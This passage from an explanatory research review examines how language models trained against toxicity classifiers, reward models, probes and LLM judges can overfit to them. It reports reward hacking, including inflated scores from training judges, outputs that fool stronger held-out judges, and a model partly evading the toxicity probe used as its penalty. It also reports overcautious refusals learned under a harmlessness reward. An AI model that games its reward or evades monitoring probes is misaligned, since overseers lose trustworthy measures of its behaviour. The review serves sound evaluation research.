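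The labels give some evidence about the judge's ordinary errors. In the English DINM test, the judge and the annotators agreed on 96 of 100 replies both before and after the edit. Before the edit, the judge flagged four fewer replies than the annotators, so it must have missed four unsafe replies. After the edit, it flagged four more than they did, so it must have wrongly flagged four safe replies and missed no unsafe ones. Nothing suggests that the edit led this model to write unsafe replies in forms the judge could not recognise, but this evidence is weak because only three unsafe replies remained.

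### Choosing settings by the judge's score

The edits were not trained on Gemini's verdicts, so they could not have exploited its errors as reinforcement learning can. A judge can still influence the result if researchers use its scores to choose the learning rate and the number of steps. This is a weaker form of the same overlap, since the scores help select among a few dozen edited models instead of shaping thousands of updates. Even here, picking the setting with the fewest unsafe replies would have favored the strongest edits, which for most models were also the most repetitive.

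The researchers avoided that by choosing the settings that produced the fewest unsafe or repetitive replies. For the three models that had collapsed, they chose a learning rate of 0.00005, a tenth of the rate in the first test. They kept the higher rate for Qwen2-7B.

The new criterion reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the researchers applied ten successive edits to each model at the tuned settings, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive again. Only Llama2-7B had steadily fewer failures as the edits accumulated. Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit.

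Choosing the best of many settings on 50 attacks also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose ten settings all have a true failure rate of 10%, or 5 failures in 50, and their results vary independently. The best of the ten will show only about 2 failures on average. Results on the same 50 attacks are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the study's results suggest it occurred. On a different set of 100 attacks, the English results no longer matched those from tuning, and the paper warns that effectiveness can drop substantially on new data. Some of the new attacks came from another benchmark, which may also have contributed to the difference.

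### Broken text and the default answer

Broken text can also score well on a classifier meant to detect the presence of something specific. In a side experiment, Mireshghallah and colleagues removed the fluency and distance terms from Mix and Match, so that only the sentiment classifier guided the rewriting. The median perplexity of the output rose to 3,825, compared with 170 for sentences written by people, so the text was probably close to gibberish. The guiding classifier still assigned 99.0% of it to the desired class. The outside classifier assigned 84.5%, almost the same as for the human sentences (85.6%), so its score did not reveal the problem.

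Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, found a similar failure in a system that writes reviews with chosen attributes, such as a negative opinion of a Mexican restaurant in the past tense. The system represents the attributes as a short list of numbers, called the code, and a language model writes the review from it. One way to get a code for a new review is to adjust the numbers until small classifiers inside the system detect the desired attributes. The resulting codes passed these classifiers but lay three to seven times as far from the training codes as the codes that worked. The language model had never learned to write from such codes, and it produced repetitive or unrelated text.

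In a test with sentiment as the only attribute, one outside classifier found the desired sentiment in 50.0% of the system's outputs, which is chance level, while another found it in 91.6%. The outputs had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for reviews that the system wrote from the code of a real review.

Bing and Shao attribute the 91.6% to the classifier answering "positive" whenever the text is broken, but that cannot be the whole explanation. A classifier that always answered "positive" would average 50%, because it would get every positive target right and every negative one wrong. This classifier got all the positive targets right but also 83% of the negative ones, so it must have picked up some sentiment from the broken text, perhaps from stray words. Their explanation better fits the classifier that scored exactly 50.0%.

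Their test with four attributes (sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense) shows default answers more clearly. Chance accuracy is about 42.5%. Broken text from one model scored 41% on 39 combinations of attributes, but 64% on a test set with a single combination (negative, male, American, present tense). When the official classifiers couldn't interpret a text, they tended to output "negative", "male" and "present", which happened to match three of the four targets in the single-combination set.

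Detoxification resembles the test with a single combination because the desired answer is always "harmless". Most comments in Civil Comments are non-toxic, so a classifier trained on them may well default to "harmless" when it cannot interpret a text. A sentiment study can detect this default by asking for negative reviews as well as positive ones, but a detoxification study has no opposite target, so it needs a separate check that the text still makes sense.

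A repetition detector would provide only part of that check. Bing and Shao had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate 20 of the broken reviews, and it rated none of them fluent. Nine were loops or jumbles of words. The other eleven were mostly grammatical but unrelated to restaurants, such as fragments of city news, and a detector for extreme repetition alone would miss them. Diversity measures can even score broken text as more diverse than repaired text. Random word combinations rarely repeat, so the share of distinct word pairs was 0.50 in the broken text, and it fell to about 0.30 when Bing and Shao added a penalty that kept the codes close to the training data. Perplexity did reflect the improvement, falling from 132 to around 20.

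*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety models may count incoherent output as successful steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that evaluations of steered models still focus on harmfulness and refusal rates, and that one evaluation covered 17 safety datasets without testing coherence.

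A fluency test can miss failures, depending on which replies it scores. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), a later study of knowledge editing, scores fluency on replies to safe requests, whereas Wang and colleagues scored it on replies to attacks. The newer measure shows whether the edit has harmed ordinary use, but a model that answers normal questions well and becomes incoherent only under attack would pass both the fluency and safety tests.

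## Text detoxification contests judged by software and by people

In a text detoxification contest, systems rewrite toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, for instance by turning a question with a swear word into "What is this about?" The score covers meaning and fluency as well as toxicity, so repetitive or broken output is less likely to win. In the largest contest, the same public toxicity classifier scored many systems, and people then judged a sample of the same outputs.

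RUSSE 2022 was the first such contest for Russian. According to Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, its toxic sentences came from Russian social media. Crowd workers wrote polite versions, and the organisers kept those that other workers judged, with at least 90% agreement, to be harmless and faithful to the original. People rated the competing systems on toxicity, meaning and fluency. The organisers also compared automatic measures with these human ratings and, according to Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024), in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, identified ChrF as a possible substitute for human judgement. The next contest's score included ChrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a rewrite shares with one written by a person.

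### How the 2024 contest scored its entries

PAN, a series of text analysis contests, ran a larger version in nine languages. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, give the automatic score for n toxic sentences x and their rewrites y as

J = (1/n) · Σ T(y) · S(x, y) · F(y)

T is the official classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic. S is the similarity in meaning between the two sentences, calculated from their numerical representations, and F is ChrF. A rewrite with T = 0.9, S = 0.8 and F = 0.6 scores 0.43. The organisers released the classifier and its training data, and published the automatic rankings during the contest. They noticed that some teams tuned their systems to the measures, "leading to potential overfitting".

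The final ranking came from people. Crowd workers judged 100 rewrites per language from each of 17 teams, in three separate tasks:

- **Toxicity:** workers saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more offensive one, or neither. The rewrite got 1 if they chose the original, 0 if they chose the rewrite and 0.5 for "neither".
- **Meaning:** workers answered yes or no to whether the two sentences meant the same.
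- **Fluency:** workers rated each sentence separately, and a rewrite got 1 if it was at least as fluent as the original.

A team's human score in a language is the product of its three averages.

In the toxicity task, people judge whether a rewrite is less toxic than the original, not whether it is harmless. An unchanged sentence should score about 0.5, and a rewrite that replaces a crude insult with a milder one can score 1. Subtracting human scores from the classifier's probabilities therefore doesn't measure how much the classifier overstates detoxification, but the two resulting team rankings can be compared. The contest also focused on swearing and excluded hateful insults against people or groups, so it barely tests toxic text without swear words, where classifiers are likely to have blind spots.

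### The two rankings in 2024

Fifteen teams entered all nine languages and received human scores. The table shows the eight that people ranked highest, plus SINAI, with each team's rank among the fifteen in brackets. The last two columns show average scores for toxicity alone, where a higher score means less toxic text.

| Team | Automatic score | Human score | Non-toxicity, classifier | Non-toxicity, people |
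|---|---|---|---|---|
| SomethingAwful | 0.431 (5) | 0.774 (1) | 0.753 (7) | 0.922 (1) |
| SmurfCat | 0.523 (1) | 0.741 (2) | 0.856 (1) | 0.894 (8) |
| VitalyProtasov | 0.445 (3) | 0.723 (3) | 0.727 (8) | 0.897 (7) |
| nikita.sushko | 0.465 (2) | 0.712 (4) | 0.714 (9) | 0.900 (5) |
| erehulka | 0.435 (4) | 0.708 (5) | 0.712 (10) | 0.921 (2) |
| NLPunks | 0.364 (7) | 0.685 (6) | 0.686 (11) | 0.863 (12) |
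| mkrisnai | 0.324 (9) | 0.681 (7) | 0.685 (12) | 0.816 (15) |
| cake | 0.316 (10=) | 0.654 (8) | 0.791 (3) | 0.913 (3) |
| SINAI | 0.309 (13) | 0.576 (10) | 0.802 (2) | 0.861 (13) |

The overall rankings by software and by people agree well, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The largest change is SomethingAwful's rise from fifth to first. For toxicity alone, the correlation is only 0.41. SmurfCat drops from first to eighth and SINAI from second to thirteenth, while erehulka climbs from tenth to second.

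Rankings within one language can differ much more. The correlation between the automatic and human scores is 0.62 for the 17 teams that entered Russian, but only 0.06 for the same number of teams in English, where the automatic scores were almost no guide to the human ranking. Team cake, which used the Kimi chatbot, ranked fifteenth in English by the automatic score and first by the human score. It had one of the lowest ChrF values (0.54) because its wording differed from the reference rewrites, yet people gave it a perfect score for fluency. The toxicity classifier did not cause the low automatic rank, since it placed cake fourth. Under human scoring, nikita.sushko fell from second to fourteenth and VitalyProtasov from fourth to fifteenth, mainly because workers thought that about a quarter of their rewrites had changed the meaning. People rated both teams among the best on toxicity.

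A lower rank from human judges than from software is therefore poor evidence that a system overfit to the toxicity classifier, because only the toxicity scores are relevant to that question.

### Entries that used the official classifier

According to the descriptions by Dementieva and colleagues, three of the 17 teams used an official classifier in their systems, each for a different purpose.

SmurfCat's model, a version of the multilingual mT0-XL, generated several candidate rewrites, and the program returned the one that the contest's own toxicity and similarity models rated best. The classifier that scored the final texts had therefore also helped to select them.

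SmurfCat's closest comparison is nikita.sushko, which also fine-tuned mT0-XL but used the official classifier only to filter artificial training data. SmurfCat was 14 points ahead on toxicity when the classifier scored the rewrites, but 0.6 points behind when people did. This is consistent with overfitting, as is SmurfCat's toxicity rank, which was lower with people than with the classifier in seven of the nine languages and higher in none. But a team at the top of one ranking has little room to rise in another. SmurfCat also used different training data and an extra training stage. In addition, the human task gives full marks to any rewrite that is milder than the original, so its scores could fail to reflect a real improvement from mild rudeness to none.

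SINAI fell further than SmurfCat, although it is not known to have used the official classifier. It had GPT-3.5 write three rewrites and pick the best. The classifier ranked SINAI second in Chinese, but people scored it only 0.558, so more than half of the texts in its Chinese sample may have been barely less offensive than the originals. A drop as large as SmurfCat's can therefore come from the classifier's ordinary errors.

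The third team, MarSan, used a toxicity classifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, for English and Russian only. Najafi and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs of toxic and polite sentences, then trained it further with PPO and the usual drift penalty. They describe the reward model as XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned to detect toxicity, and the contest overview identifies it as the organisers' classifier. The organisers offered a large version, which they used to score the contest, and a smaller one for experiments. Neither paper makes clear which version MarSan used.

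MarSan got a human score of 0.89 in English and 0.70 in Russian. Najafi and colleagues report that it placed second in English and seventh in Russian, but in the overview's more precise figures the English entry is third, 0.001 behind mkrisnai.

This result provides little evidence about overfitting, because the reward hardly changed the score. On development data, reinforcement learning raised the official classifier's English score from 0.796 to 0.808 and left the Russian one at 0.80. In the English contest, MarSan ranked fifteenth of 17 on toxicity by the classifier's scores and tenth by people's ratings, whereas an inflated score would have placed it higher with the classifier than with people. People did not rate the model from before reinforcement learning, so the reward's effect on human ratings of toxicity is unknown.

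### Agreement with people in nine languages

Protasov and colleagues used the contest's 16,600 judged pairs of sentences to test how well three measures of a rewrite's toxicity track human judgements: the official 2024 classifier, a new classifier trained on 15 languages, and a revised measure based on the new classifier. The new classifier correlated better with human judgements than the 2024 classifier in all nine languages. The revised measure correlated best in every language except English, where it did slightly worse than the 2024 classifier.

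The revised measure compares the rewrite with both the original and a polite version written by a person. If q is the classifier's probability that a text is non-toxic, the score is

- 0 if q(rewrite) is below q(original)
- 1 if q(rewrite) is at least q(human version)
- q(rewrite) otherwise

This corrects for a classifier that scores every text too strictly. The table shows why that matters with two results from 2024, the average toxicity scores for the human-written versions and the rank correlation across the 15 teams between the old classifier's toxicity scores and people's.

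| Language | Human versions, classifier | Human versions, people | Rank correlation across teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.893 | 0.935 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.795 | 0.941 | 0.75 |
| Ukrainian | 0.877 | 0.990 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.809 | 0.863 | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.61 |
| Russian | 0.887 | 0.990 | 0.61 |
| Hindi | 0.367 | 0.975 | 0.59 |
| English | 0.864 | 0.970 | 0.34 |
| Chinese | 0.266 | 0.963 | −0.10 |

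In Chinese, the classifier rated polite sentences written by people as probably toxic, and its ranking of the teams was unrelated to the human ranking. It was nearly as strict in Hindi but still ranked the teams moderately well, since judging every team too strictly need not change their order. The English figure is low because people scored 13 of the 15 teams between 0.938 and 0.976, and with 100 texts per team, much of the order within that range could be chance.

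The revision removes the benefit of getting a better classifier score than the human version, which should make a system that uses the classifier to choose its outputs look less exceptional. An insult that the classifier misses can still get full marks. The revision also creates a new problem, because an unchanged toxic sentence gets full marks if the classifier rates it no more toxic than the human version.

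In eight of the nine languages (all but Chinese), at least one language model prompted to compare the two sentences matched human judgments more closely than the revised measure did. GPT-4.1-mini was consistently strong. On the RUSSE data, however, the revised measure beat the two language models tested, although language models had done much better on the Russian sentences from 2024. The best automatic judge for a language may depend on the texts and systems being judged.

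### The 2025 contest and a classifier used as a gate

In 2025, PAN adopted the new classifier and the revised measure. It also replaced ChrF, which had almost no correlation with human fluency ratings in seven of the nine languages. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes six additional languages. Under the new rules, a baseline that copied the input averaged 0.61 for toxicity across the original nine languages and scored 0.70 in Spanish.

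A language model, rather than people, produced the second ranking that year. The organisers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human judgements from RUSSE and the 2024 contest, then used it to score toxicity and meaning. They reused the automatic score for fluency because none of the language models they tried closely matched human judgements.

| Team | Automatic score (rank) | Language model judge's score (rank) |
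|---|---|---|
| ducanhhbtt | 0.6852 (1) | 0.798 (2) |
| MetaDetox | 0.6850 (2) | 0.812 (1) |
| sky.Duan | 0.676 (3) | 0.765 (8) |
| adugeen | 0.670 (6) | 0.775 (3) |
| d1n910 | 0.604 (13) | 0.742 (9) |
| ylmmcl | 0.612 (11) | 0.714 (13) |

Across the 14 teams in the nine-language ranking, the correlation is 0.81. sky.Duan moved the most, falling from third to eighth, though it finished within 0.003 of four teams above it. The rankings share a fluency score, so they agree more than independent rankings would, and neither shows how people would have ordered the teams.

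MetaDetox chose among its candidates partly by toxicity, but the overview does not name the classifier. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe team ylmmcl's system in more detail in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*. The system marked swear words and slurs from a public list, and an mT0 model rewrote the sentence. If a small classifier then gave the result a probability of toxicity above 0.5, the sentence went through the rewriting model again. The team trained this classifier on the same public dataset that the organisers had used for the official one. The team reports ninth place with a score of 0.612, but the overview's table has eleven teams at or above that score.

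The starting model for ylmmcl also ran in the contest as a baseline, so this is the closest to a controlled comparison. Averaged over nine languages, the official toxicity score was 0.877 for ylmmcl and 0.880 for the baseline. The language model judge gave them 0.943 and 0.938. The official score therefore shows no gain from the gate, exaggerated or not. The overall automatic score fell from 0.675 for the baseline to 0.612 for ylmmcl because the rewritten texts preserved less of the original meaning and were less fluent.

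Even here, the classifier was one of several differences. Lai-Lopez and colleagues had also trained the model further, partly on artificial sentences, and added the word markings. According to the overview, their system also used evaluation metrics to choose among the outputs of three models, a step absent from their own paper. Isolating the classifier's effect would require a team to submit the same system with and without it and have people rate both, which no team in either contest did.

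## Experiments that keep a second reward model or probe out of training

A controlled experiment can isolate a classifier's effect, which the detoxification contests could not do. Researchers train a language model on one model's scores and, throughout training, also score its outputs with a second model whose scores are not used in training. Most such experiments measure the general quality of a chatbot's answers rather than toxicity, because developers routinely train chatbots with reward models.

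### Anthropic's split of its preference data

Anthropic, an AI company, ran an early test for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowd workers chatted with language models that offered two replies at each turn. The workers picked the more helpful reply, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model learned from these choices to score replies. If it gives two replies the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that people will prefer A with probability

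1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A lead of 1 point therefore predicts that 73% of people will prefer A, and a lead of 2 points predicts 88%.

The researchers divided the choices into two halves and fitted a reward model to each. They trained language models on the scores of one reward model and used the other only for measurement. The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model scored the outputs higher on average than the held-out one did. The researchers repeated the test with reward models and language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. Language models trained on small reward models eventually got poor scores from the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

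The gap between the two scores probably understates the problem. Both halves of the data came from the same crowd workers judging the same kinds of replies, so the two reward models can share errors, and the researchers call the results inconclusive for that reason. A held-out reward model cannot reveal a mistake that the workers made in both halves, and Anthropic's staff agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

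Anthropic also had people compare snapshots of its final models from different stages of training. The reward model's scores substantially overestimated how much people would prefer the later snapshots. But the reward model had scored replies to ready-made conversations, while people judged conversations they had held themselves. When the researchers used the reward model to score those same conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. A difference between automatic scores and human ratings is therefore good evidence of overfitting only if both come from the same texts.

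### A large reward model in place of people

Human ratings at every stage of training are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper from OpenAI, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The researchers used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs from a language model, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised the language model's answers for a small model's score and checked how the gold score changed.

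The measure of optimisation is how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The average logarithm that Faal and colleagues held near 18 during their detoxification training is known as the KL divergence, and the distance d is its square root. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score fitted these curves:

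Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the improvement. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

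The coefficients vary between reward models, so this example uses invented ones. Let α be 0.8 and β be 0.2, and suppose that the training score rises by 0.9 for each unit of distance. (The real training scores also rose roughly in a straight line.)

| Candidates (n) | Distance d | Gain in training score | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
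| 150 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.85 | 0.53 |

The gold score peaks at about 150 candidates. From four candidates to 60,000, the training score quadruples, but the gold score ends almost where it started. The training score overstates the gain well before the peak, when the answers are still getting better. It is already about 40% too high with four candidates, the number Welbl and colleagues used for rejection sampling.

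Distances are not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moved the language model much further than best-of-n did for the same gain. Faal and colleagues' distance of about 4.2 therefore does not mean that their model had passed a peak. In OpenAI's experiments, a penalty for drifting from the original model, which most detoxification studies use, stopped the drift earlier but did not change the gold score at any given distance. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

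The gold score would have kept rising if the training score were the gold score plus random noise, with both normally distributed and independent. Its decline therefore requires another kind of error, probably from answers unlike any that the small reward model had learned to judge.

A gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest training score out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher training score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above the sponge. The researchers note that their experiment cannot detect errors like this, where the gold model's own scores don't match what people want.

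### Later confirmations and revisions

Later work supports the initial rise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They also proved, for a simplified model in which answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that optimisation to a distance d can improve quality by at most √2 · σ · d, however accurate the reward model is.

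The number of human comparisons also limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues varied it from 600 to 300,000, and the highest gold score reached with each reward model grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The formula fitted well even when a third of the labels were wrong, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model.

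Over-optimisation can occur even without a reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality rises and then falls with DPO too.

However, true quality does not always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis in which true quality could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the reward model's errors. A reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

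### Toxicity probes inside the model

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* applies a held-out test to toxicity. Its probes are logistic regressions, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and convert it into a probability that the reply is toxic. The researchers asked Gemma-3-1B, a small open model without safety training, to respond to toxic news comments. They labelled the replies with a RoBERTa text classifier from the Detoxify project and trained each probe on 500 of them.

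In the main experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The researchers used either the probes or the RoBERTa classifier to pick the least and most toxic of the five, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the least toxic one. They also tried fine-tuning the model on toxic comments, which normally makes it more toxic, with the probe's score as a penalty. In that case the model could learn directly to change whatever the probe measured.

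The study compares three groups of probes after training. The first group supplied the training signal. The second group, two held-out probes, learned from other replies and had no part in training the model. The third group is two new probes that the researchers fitted to the trained model's activations to see whether toxicity was still detectable there. The table gives each group's AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

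| Training method | Toxic replies per 100, by RoBERTa | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by RoBERTa | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
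| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO reduced toxic replies from 23 per 100 to between 11 and 15. The probes that had guided it could still tell toxic replies from harmless ones, so the model had not learned to hide toxicity from them. Training with a penalty from one probe lowered that probe's AUC by 0.032 and the held-out probes' AUC by 0.010, compared with training without a penalty. Retrained probes recovered the lost accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model partly evaded the specific probe it trained on, but the difference is small and they ran each experiment only once. The penalty's effect on toxicity, 3 replies in 100, could easily be due to chance.

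A high AUC does not rule out an overstated gain. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score falls by an equal amount. The researchers believe the scores shifted in roughly this way, because resetting a probe's threshold restored much of its accuracy. Most detoxification studies measure toxicity by counting replies that score above a fixed threshold. After such a shift, that count would improve even if the replies had not changed in a way that mattered to readers.

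Agreement was weakest when the RoBERTa classifier had picked the pairs, with an AUC of 0.866 for the held-out probes and 0.770 for the retrained ones. Overfitting to RoBERTa could explain this, since the probes might still detect toxic replies that RoBERTa scored as harmless. It could also be chance. If the researchers calculated AUC on the same 100 replies, only about 11 were toxic, and the standard error of the 0.866 is about 0.07.

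Every figure in the table depends on RoBERTa's labels. The researchers used them to train the probes, to test the probes, and to count the model's toxic replies after training. If the model had shifted towards insults that RoBERTa misses, all of these measures would have missed them too. The held-out probes can show whether the model learned to evade one particular probe, but not whether toxicity fell as much as RoBERTa's count suggests.

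### Language-model judges as reward and measure

In newer work, the reward often comes from a language model that grades each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the question. The same judge sometimes measures the result. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that scores rose on both the training questions and questions kept out of training, but one judge graded both sets, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not yet compared it with people or other judges. Testing on new questions can show that the model has not merely memorised answers, but it cannot rule out that the model has learned to exploit the judge. The same limitation applies to Quark and the other detoxification studies that tested new prompts with the classifier that had supplied the reward.

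Two studies measured how much using the same judge for training and scoring can inflate the result. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

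The gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 points. Only the 15-point increase counts as an overstated gain, because any constant leniency in the training judge cancels out. Yang and colleagues likewise draw no conclusion from the size of the gap at any one time. The table shows average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600). The training judge's score is the stronger judge's score plus the reported gap.

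| Questions | Model size | Training judge | Stronger judge | Stronger judge's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 68.5% | 28.2% | 31.2% |
| Medical | 4B | 70.1% | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| Medical | 1.7B | 66.3% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Science | 8B | 87.6% | 50.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | 4B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 63.2% |
| Science | 1.7B | 82.5% | 34.4% | 50.3% |

The training judge scores the 4B model slightly higher than the 8B model on both sets of questions. The stronger judge scores the 8B model higher, by 5 points on medicine and 9 on science. A judge used for training can therefore get the ranking of models wrong, as well as the size of their improvement.

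In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three leading models from different companies check individual criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied at regular checkpoints. They counted a credit as wrong if all three models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. These figures are probably too low because the panel had to be unanimous.

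Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion, in nearly the same proportions, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many. A second judge may therefore miss much of what the first one missed, even if it is more accurate overall.

A better judge also cannot fix a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that the judges giving an overall opinion preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

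In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories. The judges and the gold model that checked them were also Qwen3 models. In one run, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two stories. The gold model's Elo rating of the writer peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the last recorded step. By the usual conversion, the gold model would prefer the final version to the peak version about 15% of the time. Each judge's ratings have their own scale, so the study doesn't report the overstatement in points.

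A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories poorly predicted how well it worked as a reward. The judge in that run agreed with the gold model on about 83% of story pairs. An untrained judge that agreed on only 60% produced a writer with a higher final rating (542). In seven of eight comparisons, judges that gave only a verdict produced better writers than judges that reasoned first, although the reasoning judges were more accurate. The better results are also open to doubt. In one run, 94% of the stories from the writer's highest-rated stage began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked another Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose those from the supposedly better writers only 42 times.

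*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite, that training with reasoning judges produced models with higher gold scores. But some of those models had learned to write outputs that also fooled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. *Checking the Checkers* cites a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark for outputs that fooled a gold judge in this way. A model can exploit a held-out judge without training on its scores. This is probably more likely when the two judges are closely related, as in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), where GPT-OSS-20B is one of the training judges and GPT-OSS-120B grades the result.

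A shared or related judge does not always inflate the gain. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an automatic procedure improved a research assistant's prompt using judges from the assistant's own model family. On 12 new tasks, the gain was 0.069 when scored by those judges and 0.129 when scored by a judge from another company, so the related judges, if anything, understated the improvement. Rewriting a prompt also gives an optimizer little room to exploit a judge's errors.

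*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used language models both to supply the reward and to judge harmful behaviour. To check the judge, the three authors rated 150 responses without knowing its scores or the stage of training. The judge's ratings agreed with theirs almost as well as theirs agreed with one another's (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.786 against 0.807). Because the judge rated some types of response as less harmful than the authors did, they use its scores to track changes during training rather than to measure absolute levels of harm.

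### From preference scores to toxicity

Measured gains in detoxification are limited because a toxicity rate cannot fall below zero. If a classifier flags 10% of a model's outputs, the measured improvement can be at most 10 percentage points. Preference scores for general quality have no such limit, and training can keep raising them long after the answers have stopped improving.

Writing something harmless is also much easier than writing a good medical answer. Anthropic's researchers noticed that a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Many of their earlier models had learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. This over-optimisation made the models unhelpful rather than secretly harmful. If detoxification works the same way, heavy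 training against a classifier will mostly produce bland text, and the reported fall in toxicity could be about right even though the model has become less useful.

Other differences make toxicity classifiers easier to exploit. Most of them learned from comments written by people, whereas OpenAI's small reward models learned from answers by the kind of language model they would later train. Toxicity classifiers also tend to be small (the standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters), and smaller reward models held up worse under optimisation in both the Anthropic and OpenAI experiments.

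The preference experiments therefore give good reason to expect some overstatement when a toxicity classifier supplies the reward, but their figures cannot be used to estimate its size. They also don't show whether true toxicity would rise again as training continued. Testing that would require human ratings of outputs from several stages of the same reinforcement learning run, and Lu and colleagues collected ratings only for the finished Quark model.

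## Perspective API as labeller, filter and judge

A held-out check on detoxification needs a second classifier that makes different errors. For most of the past decade, toxicity researchers instead used Perspective API for nearly everything, including labelling datasets, filtering training text and scoring the finished models. Its mistakes could therefore enter a study at several points, with no other classifier to reveal them.

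### How one classifier became the standard

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the Perspective API project to a meeting between a Jigsaw team and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The team wanted to help websites moderate comments, and in its documentation it advised against using the classifier to moderate without people. Crowd workers labelled the training comments without seeing the conversations they came from.

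Hartmann and colleagues point out that the workers' instructions were looser than the usual definition of toxicity. That definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, but the instructions required only one of the two.

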